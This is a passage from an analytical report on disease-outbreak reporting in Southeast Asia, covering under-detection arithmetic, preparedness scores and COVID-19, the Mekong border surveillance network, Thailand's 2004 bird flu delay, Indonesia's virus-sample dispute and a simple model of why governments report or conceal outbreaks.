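Unequal capacity distorts any comparison based on reports. The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that officials detect and report. Suppose state A has 150 outbreaks in a year and reports 20 per cent of them, while state B has 100 and reports 50 per cent:

- State A: 150 × 0.20 = 30 reports
- State B: 100 × 0.50 = 50 reports

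A neighbour who sees only the reports would conclude that B is more dangerous, although A had 50% more outbreaks. If the neighbour also knows the share of outbreaks that each country reports, dividing the reports by those shares gives the true numbers: 30 ÷ 0.20 = 150 for A, and 50 ÷ 0.50 = 100 for B.

Nobody knows exactly what share of outbreaks is detected, because nobody has counted the ones that went unnoticed. Health ministries can more easily measure reporting completeness, the share of clinics expected to report that did so. They can do this if every clinic must file a weekly report even when it has seen no cases, because they can then tell a clinic that had no cases from one that did not report.

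Dividing reported outbreaks by completeness, the share of clinics that report, corrects part of the error. Suppose 40 per cent of A's clinics report and all of B's do, and a reporting clinic in either country catches half of the outbreaks around it. The countries then report 20 and 50 per cent of their outbreaks, as before. The correction gives 30 ÷ 0.40 = 75 outbreaks for A and 50 ÷ 1.00 = 50 for B. Both totals are half the true figure, but A now correctly appears to have more outbreaks. This assumes that the clinics that don't report see about as many outbreaks as the others. If they are the remote ones near a forest or a border, A's true total could be higher still.

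If A could be reporting anywhere from 15 to 30 per cent of its outbreaks, its 30 reports are consistent with 100 to 200 outbreaks. A neighbour could then say that A is probably worse off than B, but not by how much.

For the same reason, a state that improves can appear to get worse. Suppose A trains more staff and doubles the share of outbreaks it reports, from 20 to 40 per cent, while its outbreaks fall from 150 to 120. Its reports rise from 30 to 48, so A appears to have 60 per cent more disease even though it has become safer and more open. Counts of AI incidents would have the same flaw wherever countries differ in their ability to notice them.

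The imbalance in the example is realistic for Southeast Asia. Malaria remains endemic in Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Myanmar, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, according to ASEAN's *Trends & Foresight of PHE to Support Health and Economic Sustainable Growth*. Apart from Thailand, these are the six poorest of the ten members with income figures in the table.

### Whether the scores predicted COVID-19 outcomes

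COVID-19 let researchers test the scores within months of the GHS Index's first publication in October 2019. If the scores measured preparedness, countries with high scores should have found the virus sooner and lost fewer people to it. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found only weak correlations between either score and deaths up to 1 July 2020 (0.31 and 0.37). The scores also did not predict how quickly countries detected their first case.

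*Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* covered 96 countries and found that those with higher scores recorded more COVID-19 infections and deaths per million people, but fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia. The study suggests that well-prepared countries tested more and so found more of their cases, which would make them state B in the example above.

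*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* tested that explanation by correcting for missing data. It compared countries 300 days after their first reported case, holding income constant. Based on reported deaths, countries with a 10 per cent higher GHS score had a death rate 1.03 times as high, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adjusting for unrecorded deaths lowered the ratio to 0.93, which was also not significant. Adjusting for age as well, because COVID-19 is deadlier for older people, lowered it to 0.90, at the edge of statistical significance. The detection part of WHO's external evaluations had a stronger association, with a ratio of 0.73.

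The corrected figures depend on uncertain estimates of how many deaths went unrecorded. A comparison between countries also cannot prove that preparedness saved lives, because well-prepared countries may differ from others in ways the study did not measure. But the change is in the direction we would expect if the under-detection explanation were right.

The link between scores and deaths also changed over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the larger European Union countries and Britain, higher scores went with more deaths early in the pandemic, had no relation to deaths by the end of 2020, and went with fewer deaths by July 2021. These countries are rich and have fairly good records, so missing data probably explains less of the reversal there. *Learning from COVID-19*, a review of studies that used the self-assessments, found that higher scores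 generally went with fewer cases, but that some high scorers still had high death rates.

This evidence is incomplete for ASEAN. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* dropped five of its 96 countries, including Cambodia and Laos, because they had no usable data on COVID-19 deaths. The scores are hardest to test on the states with the least complete records. On balance, they look more useful as a rough guide to how much of its disease a country will find and record than as a forecast of how many people will die. A reporting network needs that guide more than it needs a forecast of deaths.

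### Attempts to narrow the gap

Training has been the most common remedy. Field epidemiology programmes teach health officers to investigate outbreaks by supervising them on real ones, and the ASEAN Plus Three Field Epidemiology Training Network links members' programmes with those of China, Japan and South Korea. WHO's external evaluation gave Malaysia four out of five for this type of training. A newer effort trains staff of emergency operations centres (EOCs). The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) has worked on it with ASEAN's EOC Network since 2023, and in November 2025 newly trained instructors from Cambodia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand led a week-long course in Jakarta, according to UKHSA's *IHR-SP partnership reaches milestone*. Cambodia is one of the poorest members, so its supplying instructors is a good sign. However, UKHSA's account describes only the courses delivered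 and gives no evidence that any country has since handled an outbreak faster.

Laboratory networks let a country that lacks a test send specimens to one that has it. According to Xiao and colleagues, several Pacific island states already have formal agreements to do this with larger neighbours or regional hubs, because keeping every rare test at home would cost too much. The same reasoning applies to Laos or Timor-Leste. ASEAN's model agreement for moving specimens was still a plan at the time of the Phuket workshop.

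Lead-country roles let weaker members benefit from the stronger members' skills. Malaysia, which leads the EOC Network, scored four or five out of five on emergency operations in its external evaluation. Indonesia's ABVC scans the media for signs of outbreaks, so a government without its own analysts gets the same report as Singapore. But media scanning cannot find an outbreak that no journalist or clinic has noticed. The centre's role was still unsettled after several years of work. In February 2025, British advisers held a three-day workshop to help it refine its remit and strategy, according to UKHSA's *Strengthening public health surveillance across Southeast Asia*.

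One outbreak suggests that such connections can help a country with modest scores. Xiao and colleagues report that when banh mi sandwiches spread *Salmonella* in Vietnam in 2024, the authorities quickly confirmed the cause and warned the public, and a WHO network of food safety agencies sped up the exchange of information. Vietnam had rated its overall capacity at only 54 the year before. This is a single case, and the account comes from WHO staff crediting a WHO network.

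The self-assessments are mixed on whether the gap is closing. Between 2021 and 2023 Cambodia's score rose from 57 to 68 and that of Laos from 51 to 55, while Singapore's stayed at 94 and Vietnam's fell by ten points. In WHO's 2024 figures Laos was still at 55, and the Philippines had fallen to 62 from 67 in 2022. These scores don't show how much of any change came from training, other spending or the way officials filled in the form. The second external evaluations of Laos, the Philippines and Timor-Leste allow a better comparison, although WHO has revised its scoring tool since the first round. If ASEAN adopted the 7-1-7 target, it would have a better measure still, because it could compare how many days each country took to detect and report outbreaks before and after the training.

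## What officials say about sharing disease data across borders

Officials' accounts show what happens when they try to share data across borders, which capacity scores don't measure. For *Sharing public health data and information across borders*, Liverani, Teng and colleagues (2018) asked officials about this in 60 meetings in Cambodia and Vietnam between January and April 2016. Most of the people they met valued the exchanges, which warned them of emergencies and let them compare methods. They also explained why data arrived late, didn't match other countries' figures or had little influence.

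### How the interviews worked

The researchers looked for people who worked, or had recently worked, on regional health programmes. They drew up a first list with local partners, then found more people through those they met (snowball sampling). In Cambodia they held ten meetings with national officials, ten with provincial health departments and eight with international organisations or charities. In Vietnam the numbers were ten, eighteen and four. They met people individually or in groups of up to six colleagues. The questions varied with each person's job. The researchers sorted the answers into three categories: the data themselves, the channels that carried them, and the rules and institutions around them.

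This method is good at revealing how sharing breaks down, but it can't show how often, because nobody timed the reports or counted the ones that never arrived. The sample left out people outside the programmes, who might have thought less of them. Liverani and colleagues also warn that officials may have given answers that reflected well on their institutions, especially in formal group meetings at government departments. An official who had held back an outbreak for political or economic reasons would have been unlikely to admit it there. The fieldwork is now ten years old and covers only two of ASEAN's eleven members.

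### Why the figures don't match

An international expert in Cambodia raised the under-detection problem described in the previous section. But even countries with equally good clinics could produce figures that don't match, because they count different things.

Some officials wanted a regional analysis of imported malaria and dengue to see how far travellers spread these diseases. But countries defined an imported case differently, partly depending on whether they saw movement within their borders or across them as the main driver of disease. A patient who caught malaria in another province might therefore be counted as an imported case in one country and a local case in another. HIV experts in Vietnam had a similar difficulty with surveys of high-risk groups, such as people who inject drugs. The many pilot studies used different methods and were hard to combine.

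A single country could also have two sets of figures. In Cambodia, village malaria workers reported to the National Malaria Centre, while the national health information system collected its own data, and the two systems were poorly connected. One malaria epidemiologist wondered which set Cambodia was sharing.

The governments along the Mekong decided to build a regional malaria database, but their systems recorded cases by different units, including townships, provinces, operational districts and communes. Officials held several meetings and settled the indicators in about three days of talks. They agreed on confirmed cases by species of parasite, the number of people tested, hospital admissions, severe cases, deaths, and reporting completeness, which lets modellers allow for missing cases. The negotiators succeeded by limiting themselves to basic indicators and making allowances for weaker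 systems. For example, countries would include private clinics' data only if they had them. The talks were quick by ASEAN's standards, but malaria was familiar and all these governments had already agreed to eliminate it.

Common indicators don't help if the recipient doubts the data. A Cambodian health manager said that some countries' district hospitals could run many tests, so "when they report pneumonia, it is really pneumonia". Cambodia's own reports relied on symptoms, and its partners called them unreliable. A country without laboratories therefore finds fewer outbreaks, and its neighbours may discount the ones it does find. Such doubt is particularly harmful for alerts, which often can't wait for a laboratory result.

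Neighbouring countries may also disagree about whether there is anything to investigate. In 2013 Vietnamese officials suspected that cholera was crossing the border and wanted a joint investigation with Cambodia. A quarantine officer recalled that most of the suspected cases had been detected only in Vietnam, "so the priorities were different". It is unclear from the interview whether Cambodia had few cases or missed them.

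### Who speaks and who may send

Officials shared much of their data by presenting slides at meetings. Some meetings were small, while others brought 40 or more people from each country. Officials valued the meetings partly because they got to know colleagues they could later call during an outbreak.

An international expert noticed that the Thai and Chinese delegates at the meetings spoke confidently about their information systems, while delegates from countries with weak systems said much less. Another expert attributed this to ownership. Vietnam took money from the Global Fund, a large international health donor, but kept full control of its data, and its delegates were more willing to share and defend their figures.

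Money also affected who set the agenda. Cambodian officials no longer had a budget to host meetings, so they attended their neighbours' meetings and had no say over the content or schedule. A senior manager complained that "Cambodia always participate, participate, participate…".

Paper forms slowed routine data. In Cambodia, district supervisors visited every health centre once a month, provincial supervisors gathered the districts' data every two months, and national supervisors visited the provinces every quarter. A record that just missed each collection could take almost six months to reach the capital. Cambodia was then building an online system with World Bank money and expected it to take about two years, so the delay may have shrunk since.

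Language was an obstacle almost everywhere except in some bilingual border areas and between Laos and Thailand, whose languages are close enough for officials to understand each other. Officials elsewhere mostly wrote to one another in English, and a Vietnamese informant said they could not explain a situation fully, even with translators at meetings. One regional website was at first only in English, and another informant said their office used it more after it was translated into Vietnamese.

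Cambodia also gave its provincial health departments more authority than Vietnam did, so they could manage much of their own cooperation with neighbouring provinces. Vietnam's central government kept control of international matters, which may have helped it coordinate in an emergency but discouraged everyday contact. A Vietnamese informant said of calling colleagues across the border, "we feel strange, we don't do it", and blamed the lack of a legal framework. Cambodian provincial officials could therefore send information to Vietnamese counterparts who did not feel free to reply. Officials in both countries considered the IHR effective for major emergencies, but regional programmes mostly relied on memoranda of understanding, which gave cautious provincial officers little protection.

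Foreign donors had paid for most of the regional networks and were cutting back by 2016. One Cambodian provincial office still had a satellite phone from a surveillance programme but no money to use it. Another had lost its funding for local staff and received only $10 to $15 a month for internet access. Thailand and, to a lesser extent, Vietnam had increased their support for neighbours, but this money went mainly to training and did not replace what the donors had withdrawn.

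### The case for a broker

Liverani and colleagues conclude that countries need an independent third party, or broker, to manage the exchange between them. They draw on the sociologist Julie Collins-Dogrul's finding that broker organisations were crucial to health cooperation on the US-Mexico border. They divide the work into three kinds. Epistemic brokering means checking data, putting them in a usable form and modelling what is missing. Cultural brokering means overcoming language barriers and building a sense of common purpose. Regulatory brokering means creating shared legal rules, including on patient records. A broker could also hold pooled funds and spend them where they would reduce the imbalance between members.

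The table matches these ideas to the five steps of disease reporting. Liverani and colleagues do not use these steps, so the matching is an interpretation of their argument.

| Step | Problem in the interviews | What a broker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Some countries lack tests and rely on symptoms | Direct pooled money to them, though it can't find a case that no clinic has noticed |
| Classify | Definitions and units differ | Negotiate common ones, check the data and estimate what is missing |
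| Notify | Provincial officers are unsure whether they may contact a neighbour | Draft rules on who may contact whom, and when |
| Share | Systems are in English, and whoever pays for a meeting sets its agenda | Translate, run the database and convene meetings on equal terms |
| Respond | Neighbours judge the same outbreak differently | Give both the same assessment and coordinate a joint investigation |

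The interviews support this list of problems better than they support the remedy. Several brokers already worked in the region, including WHO, ASEAN and the networks' own offices, but the researchers did not evaluate how well any of them performed. They also acknowledge that brokers have their own interests and can worsen inequality. *Improving institutional platforms for evidence-informed decision-making* (Mecaskey, Verboom and colleagues, 2023), a commentary that Liverani co-wrote, repeats the case for a broker but adds two difficulties. Donors had funded overlapping initiatives with little coordination, so another broker might add to the confusion. Bodies above the state level also face questions about their legitimacy and accountability.

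Two years before ASEAN's leaders agreed to create ACPHEED, Liverani and colleagues published a proposal for ASEAN to take the lead through a regional health centre that would manage members' shared data. They argued that ASEAN's work would be more likely to last because its budget did not depend entirely on foreign aid. However, most of the money promised to ACPHEED is from Japan, and its offices still lacked a shared data platform in May 2026.

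### The Mekong network

Mekong Basin Disease Surveillance (MBDS) is an older attempt to share disease data across borders. Officials from Cambodia, China, Laos, Myanmar, Thailand and Vietnam proposed the network at a meeting in Bangkok in February 1999, with support from the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity. Their health ministers signed a memorandum of understanding in 2001 and extended it in 2007 and 2015, according to MBDS's *Memorandum of Understanding*. China takes part through two southern provinces, Yunnan and Guangxi. The network's secretariat is in Thailand, where it registered as a foundation in 2012 so it could raise its own money.

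The network pairs provinces on opposite sides of a border. Each site has a coordinator, who fills in standard forms and sends them to the neighbouring province and to a national coordinator. The members agreed on the forms together. Phommasack, Jiraphongsa and colleagues (2013), in *Mekong Basin Disease Surveillance (MBDS)*, describe a schedule that depends on the danger of the disease:

- Within a day: SARS, cholera, suspected polio and other emergencies
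- Weekly: dengue, measles and typhoid
- Monthly: malaria and pneumonia
- Less often: HIV and tuberculosis

Liverani and colleagues add that reports of the most dangerous diseases, including H5N1 bird flu, must go to both WHO and the neighbouring province within 24 hours, so neighbours need not wait for WHO to release the information. Sites could adapt the reporting schedule. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Mekong Basin Disease Surveillance (MBDS) Network*, an undated case study by the network's partners, lists pneumonia as a disease to be reported weekly on the border between Laos and China and monthly between Laos, Thailand and Vietnam.

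Every border site filled in the same standard form, but the resulting data were too inconsistent for comparing provinces. MBDS (2014) compiled the sites' reports from 2008 to May 2014. In 2010 the Cambodian province of Takeo reported 25,163 cases as cholera and severe diarrhoea, while An Giang, its partner province in Vietnam, reported eight. The disease situation can hardly have differed that much across one border. Takeo recorded no deaths among more than 120,000 cases over the whole period, so it was probably counting ordinary diarrhoea while An Giang counted only suspected or confirmed cholera. The tables also contain 994 cases of "avian influenza", with two deaths, in the Thai province of Chiang Rai in 2009. H5N1 avian influenza kills a large share of the people known to catch it, so these were almost certainly cases of that year's H1N1 pandemic flu.

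### The H5N1 case between Laos and Thailand

The network's best-known success was an alert about a single patient. In February 2007 a 15-year-old girl from a suburb of Vientiane, the capital of Laos, fell ill a few days after officials had confirmed bird flu in poultry there. Puthavathana, Sangsiriwut and colleagues (2009), in *Avian Influenza Virus (H5N1) in Human, Laos*, give her medical history, and Phommasack and colleagues describe the investigation:

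| Date in 2007 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February | The girl develops symptoms |
| 15 February | She enters hospital in Vientiane |
| 17 February | Her parents take her to a private hospital in Nong Khai, Thailand |
| 19 February | The Lao response team tells Nong Khai's health office about the transfer |
| 20 February | Lao and Thai teams begin a joint investigation and take specimens |
| 21 February | A Thai laboratory finds H5N1 |
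| 27 February | Laos announces its first human case |
| 7 March | The girl dies |

Some accounts date the case to 2005, including *Southeast Asia Strategic Multilateral Dialogue on Biosecurity* (Cicero, Meyer and colleagues, 2019), which gives that year when reporting a Thai participant's comments. The date must be a mistake, because Puthavathana and colleagues state that Laos had no reported human case before 27 February 2007. Accounts also differ on who raised the alarm. In the National Bureau of Asian Research's version, the Thai coordinator alerted his Lao counterpart, and a Thai team set out for Laos in less than 24 hours. Each side may have called the other.

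Phommasack and colleagues, who include Lao and Thai officials and Rockefeller staff, emphasise that the two countries acted "without even a formal document or official agreement". Cicero and colleagues explain that Laos and Thailand belong to different WHO regions and that coordination through WHO proved difficult, so officials turned to people they knew from the Mekong network. This complicates the argument for a broker, because the officials bypassed WHO, the obvious independent third party, but knew each other because another third party had been bringing them together for years.

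The conditions were also unusually favourable. The two teams could understand each other's languages, and outbreaks in poultry had already made them alert. Even so, two days passed between the girl's transfer and the Lao team's message to Nong Khai. A Vietnamese provincial officer who felt unable to call a neighbour might have taken longer. Personal contacts also disappear when people change jobs. Phommasack and colleagues say the network succeeded partly because all its founding leaders were still involved after a decade. They acknowledge that sharing was difficult in the first three years, before trust had developed.

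Cicero and colleagues found the same reliance on personal contacts elsewhere in ASEAN. Their article summarises informal talks among current and former officials and experts from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and the United States. The participants spoke in a personal capacity, which may have made them franker than the officials in Liverani's group interviews. They said countries often shared data and samples case by case, through colleagues who knew each other. The participants wanted more formal arrangements, perhaps under ASEAN. None of these countries was in Liverani's study, and most are richer than Cambodia and Vietnam, so poverty alone doesn't seem to explain the problem.

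### Evaluations of the network and its present state

The people who run the border sites take a more positive view. Moore and Dausey (2015), in *Local cross-border disease surveillance and control*, surveyed 15 managers from 12 of the 20 sites then active and interviewed three of the network's leaders. Nearly all the managers agreed that trust and openness were important and that their work contributed to disease control. They gave themselves 3.4 out of 4 for reporting to their partner across the border, but only 2.9 each for laboratory testing and for meeting or talking with their partner. Only 36 per cent had timely access to tests for all the priority diseases. The leaders said members needed to act on the data more, not only share them.

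The survey fits what Liverani's informants said about central control. Vietnamese managers rated their reporting to partners at 2.7, compared with 3.8 for the Cambodians. For joint outbreak investigations, Vietnam's rating was higher, at 4.0 compared with 2.3. Central control may discourage routine contact without preventing cooperation in an emergency. However, only three Vietnamese and six Cambodian managers answered, and they were rating their own work. Moore and Dausey also reached them through the network's leaders, which may partly explain the favourable answers.

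The Rockefeller Foundation commissioned an independent evaluation in 2009–2010, as part of a $22 million programme for disease networks in Asia and Africa. In *Key Findings and Lessons from an Evaluation*, MacPherson, Kimball and colleagues (2013), some of whom worked for the foundation, report "conclusive and compelling evidence" that the Mekong network was effective, and credit the programme with helping to contain several outbreaks. They also report that grant recipients kept poor records of their results and that the foundation planned its exit too late. Its core funding for the network ended in 2012. Four years later Liverani's informants described unused equipment and shrinking budgets, although they were talking about regional programmes in general.

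The network still exists. In October 2023 its Cambodian coordinator told an ASEAN workshop about joint investigations, exercises and a mobile app for reporting unusual events in the border provinces, according to MBDS's *eNewsletter* (2023). Its public website has become less active. In July 2026 the newest alert was six months old, and most alerts repeated news that governments had already made public. The site is a poor guide to what provinces send each other privately, and no evaluation as detailed as Moore and Dausey's has appeared since.

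Border cooperation also continues under other names. Laos and Thailand held a two-day emergency drill in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Laos, Thailand hold joint public health emergency drill* (2026). On 3 December, more than 300 health workers and other specialists from the network's six countries practised in Mengla, Yunnan, for an imported outbreak of an unknown "disease X", including reporting it and sharing information. Xinhua called this the six countries' first joint exercise for a cross-border outbreak, although the Mekong network had run a tabletop simulation for all six in Cambodia in March 2007. Xinhua's report did not mention the network, which has had a border site in Mengla since 2003.

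## Why states have hidden outbreaks or withheld samples

Officials rarely admit in interviews that their government held back an outbreak, so the best evidence on deliberate silence comes from disputes that became public. Two involved ASEAN members and H5N1 bird flu. In 2003–04 Thailand, which had an export trade to protect, denied for weeks that the virus was killing its chickens. Indonesia reported human cases, but from late 2006 it refused to send virus samples to WHO. It wanted access to the vaccines that companies made from its samples.

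### Thailand's poultry outbreak, 2003–04

Thailand was the world's fourth-largest chicken exporter in 2003. The Christian Science Monitor's *Thai government takes heat for its handling of bird flu* put the exports at $1.3 billion a year, and the trade news service eFeedLink (2004) put them at 40 billion baht, or about $1 billion. Japan and the European Union bought at least 80 per cent of them.

Thai farmers said their birds began dying in November 2003. According to The Christian Science Monitor, agriculture officials blamed the deaths on cholera and dismissed reports of people in hospital with severe breathing problems as rumours spread by rival exporters. In January the prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra, invited television crews to film his cabinet eating chicken. eFeedLink (2004) reported that Japan lost patience and banned Thai chicken while the Thai government was still waiting for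 laboratory results on a sick child.

On 23 January 2004 Thailand's national laboratory confirmed bird flu on a farm in Suphanburi province, and the health ministry announced that two children had caught it. Both died. Two days later Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra said officials had suspected bird flu "for a few weeks" but that he had not wanted to alarm the public before they could confirm it.

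Weak detection explains part of the delay. Thailand had never recorded the virus, began testing poultry nationwide only in mid-January, and sent its first sample to Hong Kong for identification. But a test took two to eight days, so laboratory work alone doesn't explain a two-month delay. Thaksin's remark also shows that the government kept its suspicions to itself.

By the time of the announcement, the virus had spread widely. Officials recorded 149 outbreaks in 32 of Thailand's 76 provinces in the first week. *Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1, Thailand, 2004* (2005), a study co-written by staff of the Thai livestock department, concludes that the country took too long to identify the virus and that the delay contributed to the scale of the epidemic. In 2004 the virus infected 17 people, killing 12 of them, and about 62 million birds died or were slaughtered. The government set aside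 $132.5 million to compensate farmers. By March 2004 the epidemic had cost the economy an estimated 25.24 billion baht ($631 million).

At the reported export values, a week of sales to Japan and the European Union was worth $16–20 million, so eight weeks of delay would have preserved at most about $125–160 million in sales. That is far less than $631 million, but an early report would also have led to import bans. Delay was financially worse than early reporting only if prompt action would have kept the outbreak much smaller, which nobody can establish now.

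The export trade also gave Thailand a strong reason to control the disease once the outbreak was public. According to *Governing infectious disease* (Jones and Hameiri, 2015), politicians with links to the industry were well represented in Thaksin's government, which moved quickly to impose international standards and reassure foreign buyers. Thailand eventually recovered its markets, although the cost drove most small farmers out of business. Indonesia's commercial producers sold almost entirely at home, and the large companies did not pay their contract farmers for dead birds, so these companies had little interest in controlling the virus and resisted culling. Thailand had no human cases after 2006, while Indonesia still had nine in 2012.

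### Indonesia's refusal to share samples

Hong's *Viral Sovereignty* reports that Indonesia had 116 human cases of H5N1 between July 2005 and December 2007, more than any other country reported, and that 81 per cent of the patients died. Scientists abroad needed samples from these patients to track changes in the virus and develop tests and vaccines. For decades, countries had sent flu viruses to a network of laboratories run by WHO without asking for anything in return.

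Indonesia stopped sharing influenza virus samples with WHO towards the end of 2006. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that Indonesia acted after an Australian company developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given WHO. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia objected that poor countries provided the viruses for free and then could not afford the resulting products.

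Indonesia also worried about vaccine supply. An Indonesian official told Intellectual Property Watch that manufacturers could produce only 40 million doses for a world of more than six billion people (*Indonesian avian flu stance reveals potential weakness in global system*, 2007). The American health secretary, Mike Leavitt, accused Indonesia of wanting royalties. An adviser to Indonesia's health minister replied that the country wanted affordable vaccines, not money, and suggested a fund that could buy them in bulk or charge poorer countries less, according to the Taipei Times (2008).

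Indonesia also made a legal argument, claiming the same rights over its viruses that the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, gives states over the genetic resources in their territory. Under the treaty, outsiders must get a country's informed consent and agree on terms before using those resources. *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008) sets out Indonesia's position and bases it on sovereignty, transparency and fairness between rich and poor countries.

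Critics answered that the treaty protects plants, animals and other resources worth conserving, whereas everyone wanted to eradicate H5N1. The United States also argued that the revised IHR, which took effect in June 2007, required governments to share samples without preconditions. *When sovereignty risks global health*, a Project Syndicate commentary, called Indonesia's claim "dangerous and morally reprehensible".

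Fidler sets out both readings of the IHR. The American reading relies on the regulations' purpose, since countries can hardly assess a dangerous virus together if one of them withholds it. The opposing reading relies on the text, which requires states to provide "public health information" and lists examples such as laboratory results and case numbers, but not samples. In a 2006 resolution, WHO's members asked for "information and relevant biological materials", which suggests they saw the two as different. Although Indonesia had the better case on the wording, its critics had the better case on the consequences, because Indonesia was the worst-hit country and withholding its samples weakened everyone's defences, including its own.

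The dispute lasted for years. In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered six developing countries, including Indonesia, a total of $18 million towards vaccine production, but this did not settle it. In May WHO's members passed a resolution calling for timely sharing of viruses and fair sharing of benefits, but left the details for later talks. Indonesia sent some samples from two fatal cases in Bali that September. According to the Taipei Times (2009), Indonesia's new health minister, Endang Rahayu Sedyaningsih, still refused in October 2009 to resume regular sharing until there was a global mechanism.

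The same commentary, reprinted in Mmegi's *When 'sovereignty' risks global health* (2008), also accused Indonesia of no longer giving WHO timely notice of outbreaks and of sharing samples from only two of more than 135 patients since 2005. The sample count is hard to reconcile with Fidler's account, in which Indonesia supplied the vaccine strain as well as the Bali samples. If the claim about late notice is right, the dispute over samples had begun to affect outbreak reporting too.

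### From the influenza framework to the Pandemic Agreement

*Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* recounts how Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples forced WHO's members to negotiate, and how the 2009 H1N1 pandemic revived the argument over who would get vaccines. In May 2011 the members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies that receive them sign contracts with WHO. A vaccine maker might promise to donate part of its output in a pandemic or sell some at an affordable price. Manufacturers also help pay for the laboratory network. The contracts bind the companies that sign them, although the framework is not a treaty. The framework covers only influenza, so it did not apply to the virus that causes COVID-19.

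The WHO Pandemic Agreement would extend this exchange to other dangerous pathogens. WHO's members adopted the Agreement on 20 May 2025, with 124 states voting in favour (Goh, 2026, *The Pandemic Agreement and ASEAN*). They left the details of sharing to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Article 12 envisages manufacturers setting aside 10 to 20 per cent of certain products, but governments cannot ratify the Agreement until they have adopted the annex (Think Global Health, 2025).

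The Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) is still unfinished. Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026, and on 22 May WHO's members gave them another year. After a ninth round of talks on 2–13 November, they reaffirmed their aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in October, in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, that they had not yet settled even whether the annex should exclude influenza viruses.

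African countries and the European Union have proposed competing models. Under the African countries' "federated" model, national or regional institutions would keep the samples and raw data, and manufacturers would sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before gaining access. The European Union's "hybrid" model would link existing laboratories and databases through common rules and offer different forms of access. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, notes that both models include binding contracts. The two sides disagree on how standardised the contracts should be and when a company's obligations should begin. The European Union and other industrialised countries warn that imposing full obligations from the earliest research would slow science and burden small companies.

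Indonesia is again prominent in these talks, speaking for the Group for Equity, an alliance of 33 mostly developing countries that also includes Malaysia and Thailand. In September 2026 it asked that the benefits of sharing be "just as clear and agreed beforehand" as the terms of access (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). WHO's South-East Asia region, to which Thailand, Myanmar and Timor-Leste belong, also called for binding contracts. The individual positions of the other ASEAN members are less clear. In 2025 Think Global Health urged ASEAN to hold a regional dialogue to see whether it could agree on a common position. Agreement may be difficult because Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam have their own drug or vaccine manufacturers, which would have to accept whatever contracts the annex requires.

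Withholding samples gives a country leverage for these demands only while others can't get the virus elsewhere. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* recounts that in 2016 Brazilian law held up access to Zika samples, but the virus spread to Puerto Rico and American researchers obtained it there. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, therefore proposes that governments enforce benefit-sharing when they authorise and buy the finished products. At the November talks, Pakistan's delegate answered this kind of objection by saying that "availability somewhere" was not the same as timely and traceable access, and that countries would share quickly when they could see what they would get in return (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

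### A small model of the decision to report

The choice that Thailand faced can be written as a simple comparison. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning and do not estimate any real outbreak. Four quantities matter:

- R is the value of the help a government receives if it reports.
- L is what it loses in trade and tourism once others know.
- q is the probability that others discover an outbreak it conceals.
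- P is the additional penalty if they do, such as a loss of trust.

A government that reports gets R − L. A government that conceals loses L + P if others find out and nothing if they don't, so its expected result is −q(L + P). Reporting is better if R − L > −q(L + P), which rearranges to:

R + qP > (1 − q)L

If L is 100, R is 20 and P is 50, the government should report when 20 + 50q > 100 − 100q, or when q exceeds 80/150 (about 0.53). If R, the value of help, rises to 50, the threshold falls to 50/150 (about 0.33).

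| Situation | L | R | P | Report if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 50 | 0.53 |
| More help | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.33 |
| Milder trade restrictions | 60 | 20 | 50 | 0.36 |
| No penalty for concealment | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.80 |

More help or milder restrictions would each make it worthwhile for a state to report an outbreak even when the risk of being caught hiding it is much lower. This is useful for a bloc like ASEAN, whose members have never agreed to punish one another for hiding outbreaks but could agree to provide help or limit border closures. The arithmetic isn't specific to disease, so it can also describe a company or government that learns of an AI incident.

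The model explains Indonesia's refusal less well. Indonesia withheld its samples openly, so q was 1 and the condition becomes R + P > 0. Under the model, any help should have persuaded it to share. It refused because withholding gave it a chance of winning better terms, which the model leaves out. Explaining such a dispute requires comparing what a state gets for sharing now with what it expects to gain by holding out.

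### What published research adds

Malani, a law professor, and Laxminarayan, an economist, built a fuller model in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007). A government first decides how much to spend on surveillance, and WHO may subsidise it. If the government detects an outbreak, it chooses whether to report. WHO can respond to a report with medical help, and trading partners with sanctions. The government reports if the sanctions cost it no more than the help is worth:

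sanctions ≤ (epidemic risk without help − epidemic risk with help) × harm of an epidemic at home

For example, if help would cut the risk of an epidemic from 30 to 10 per cent, and an epidemic would do 400 units of harm, help is worth 0.2 × 400 = 80 units. The government would accept sanctions of up to 80 units to get it.

Unlike the small model, this version accounts for the fact that a hidden outbreak can grow into an epidemic at home. It also assumes that nobody punishes concealment afterwards, partly because sanctions against a country in the middle of an epidemic would be politically unacceptable. That corresponds to P = 0 in the small model, where a state will report only if help is generous or the risk of discovery is high.

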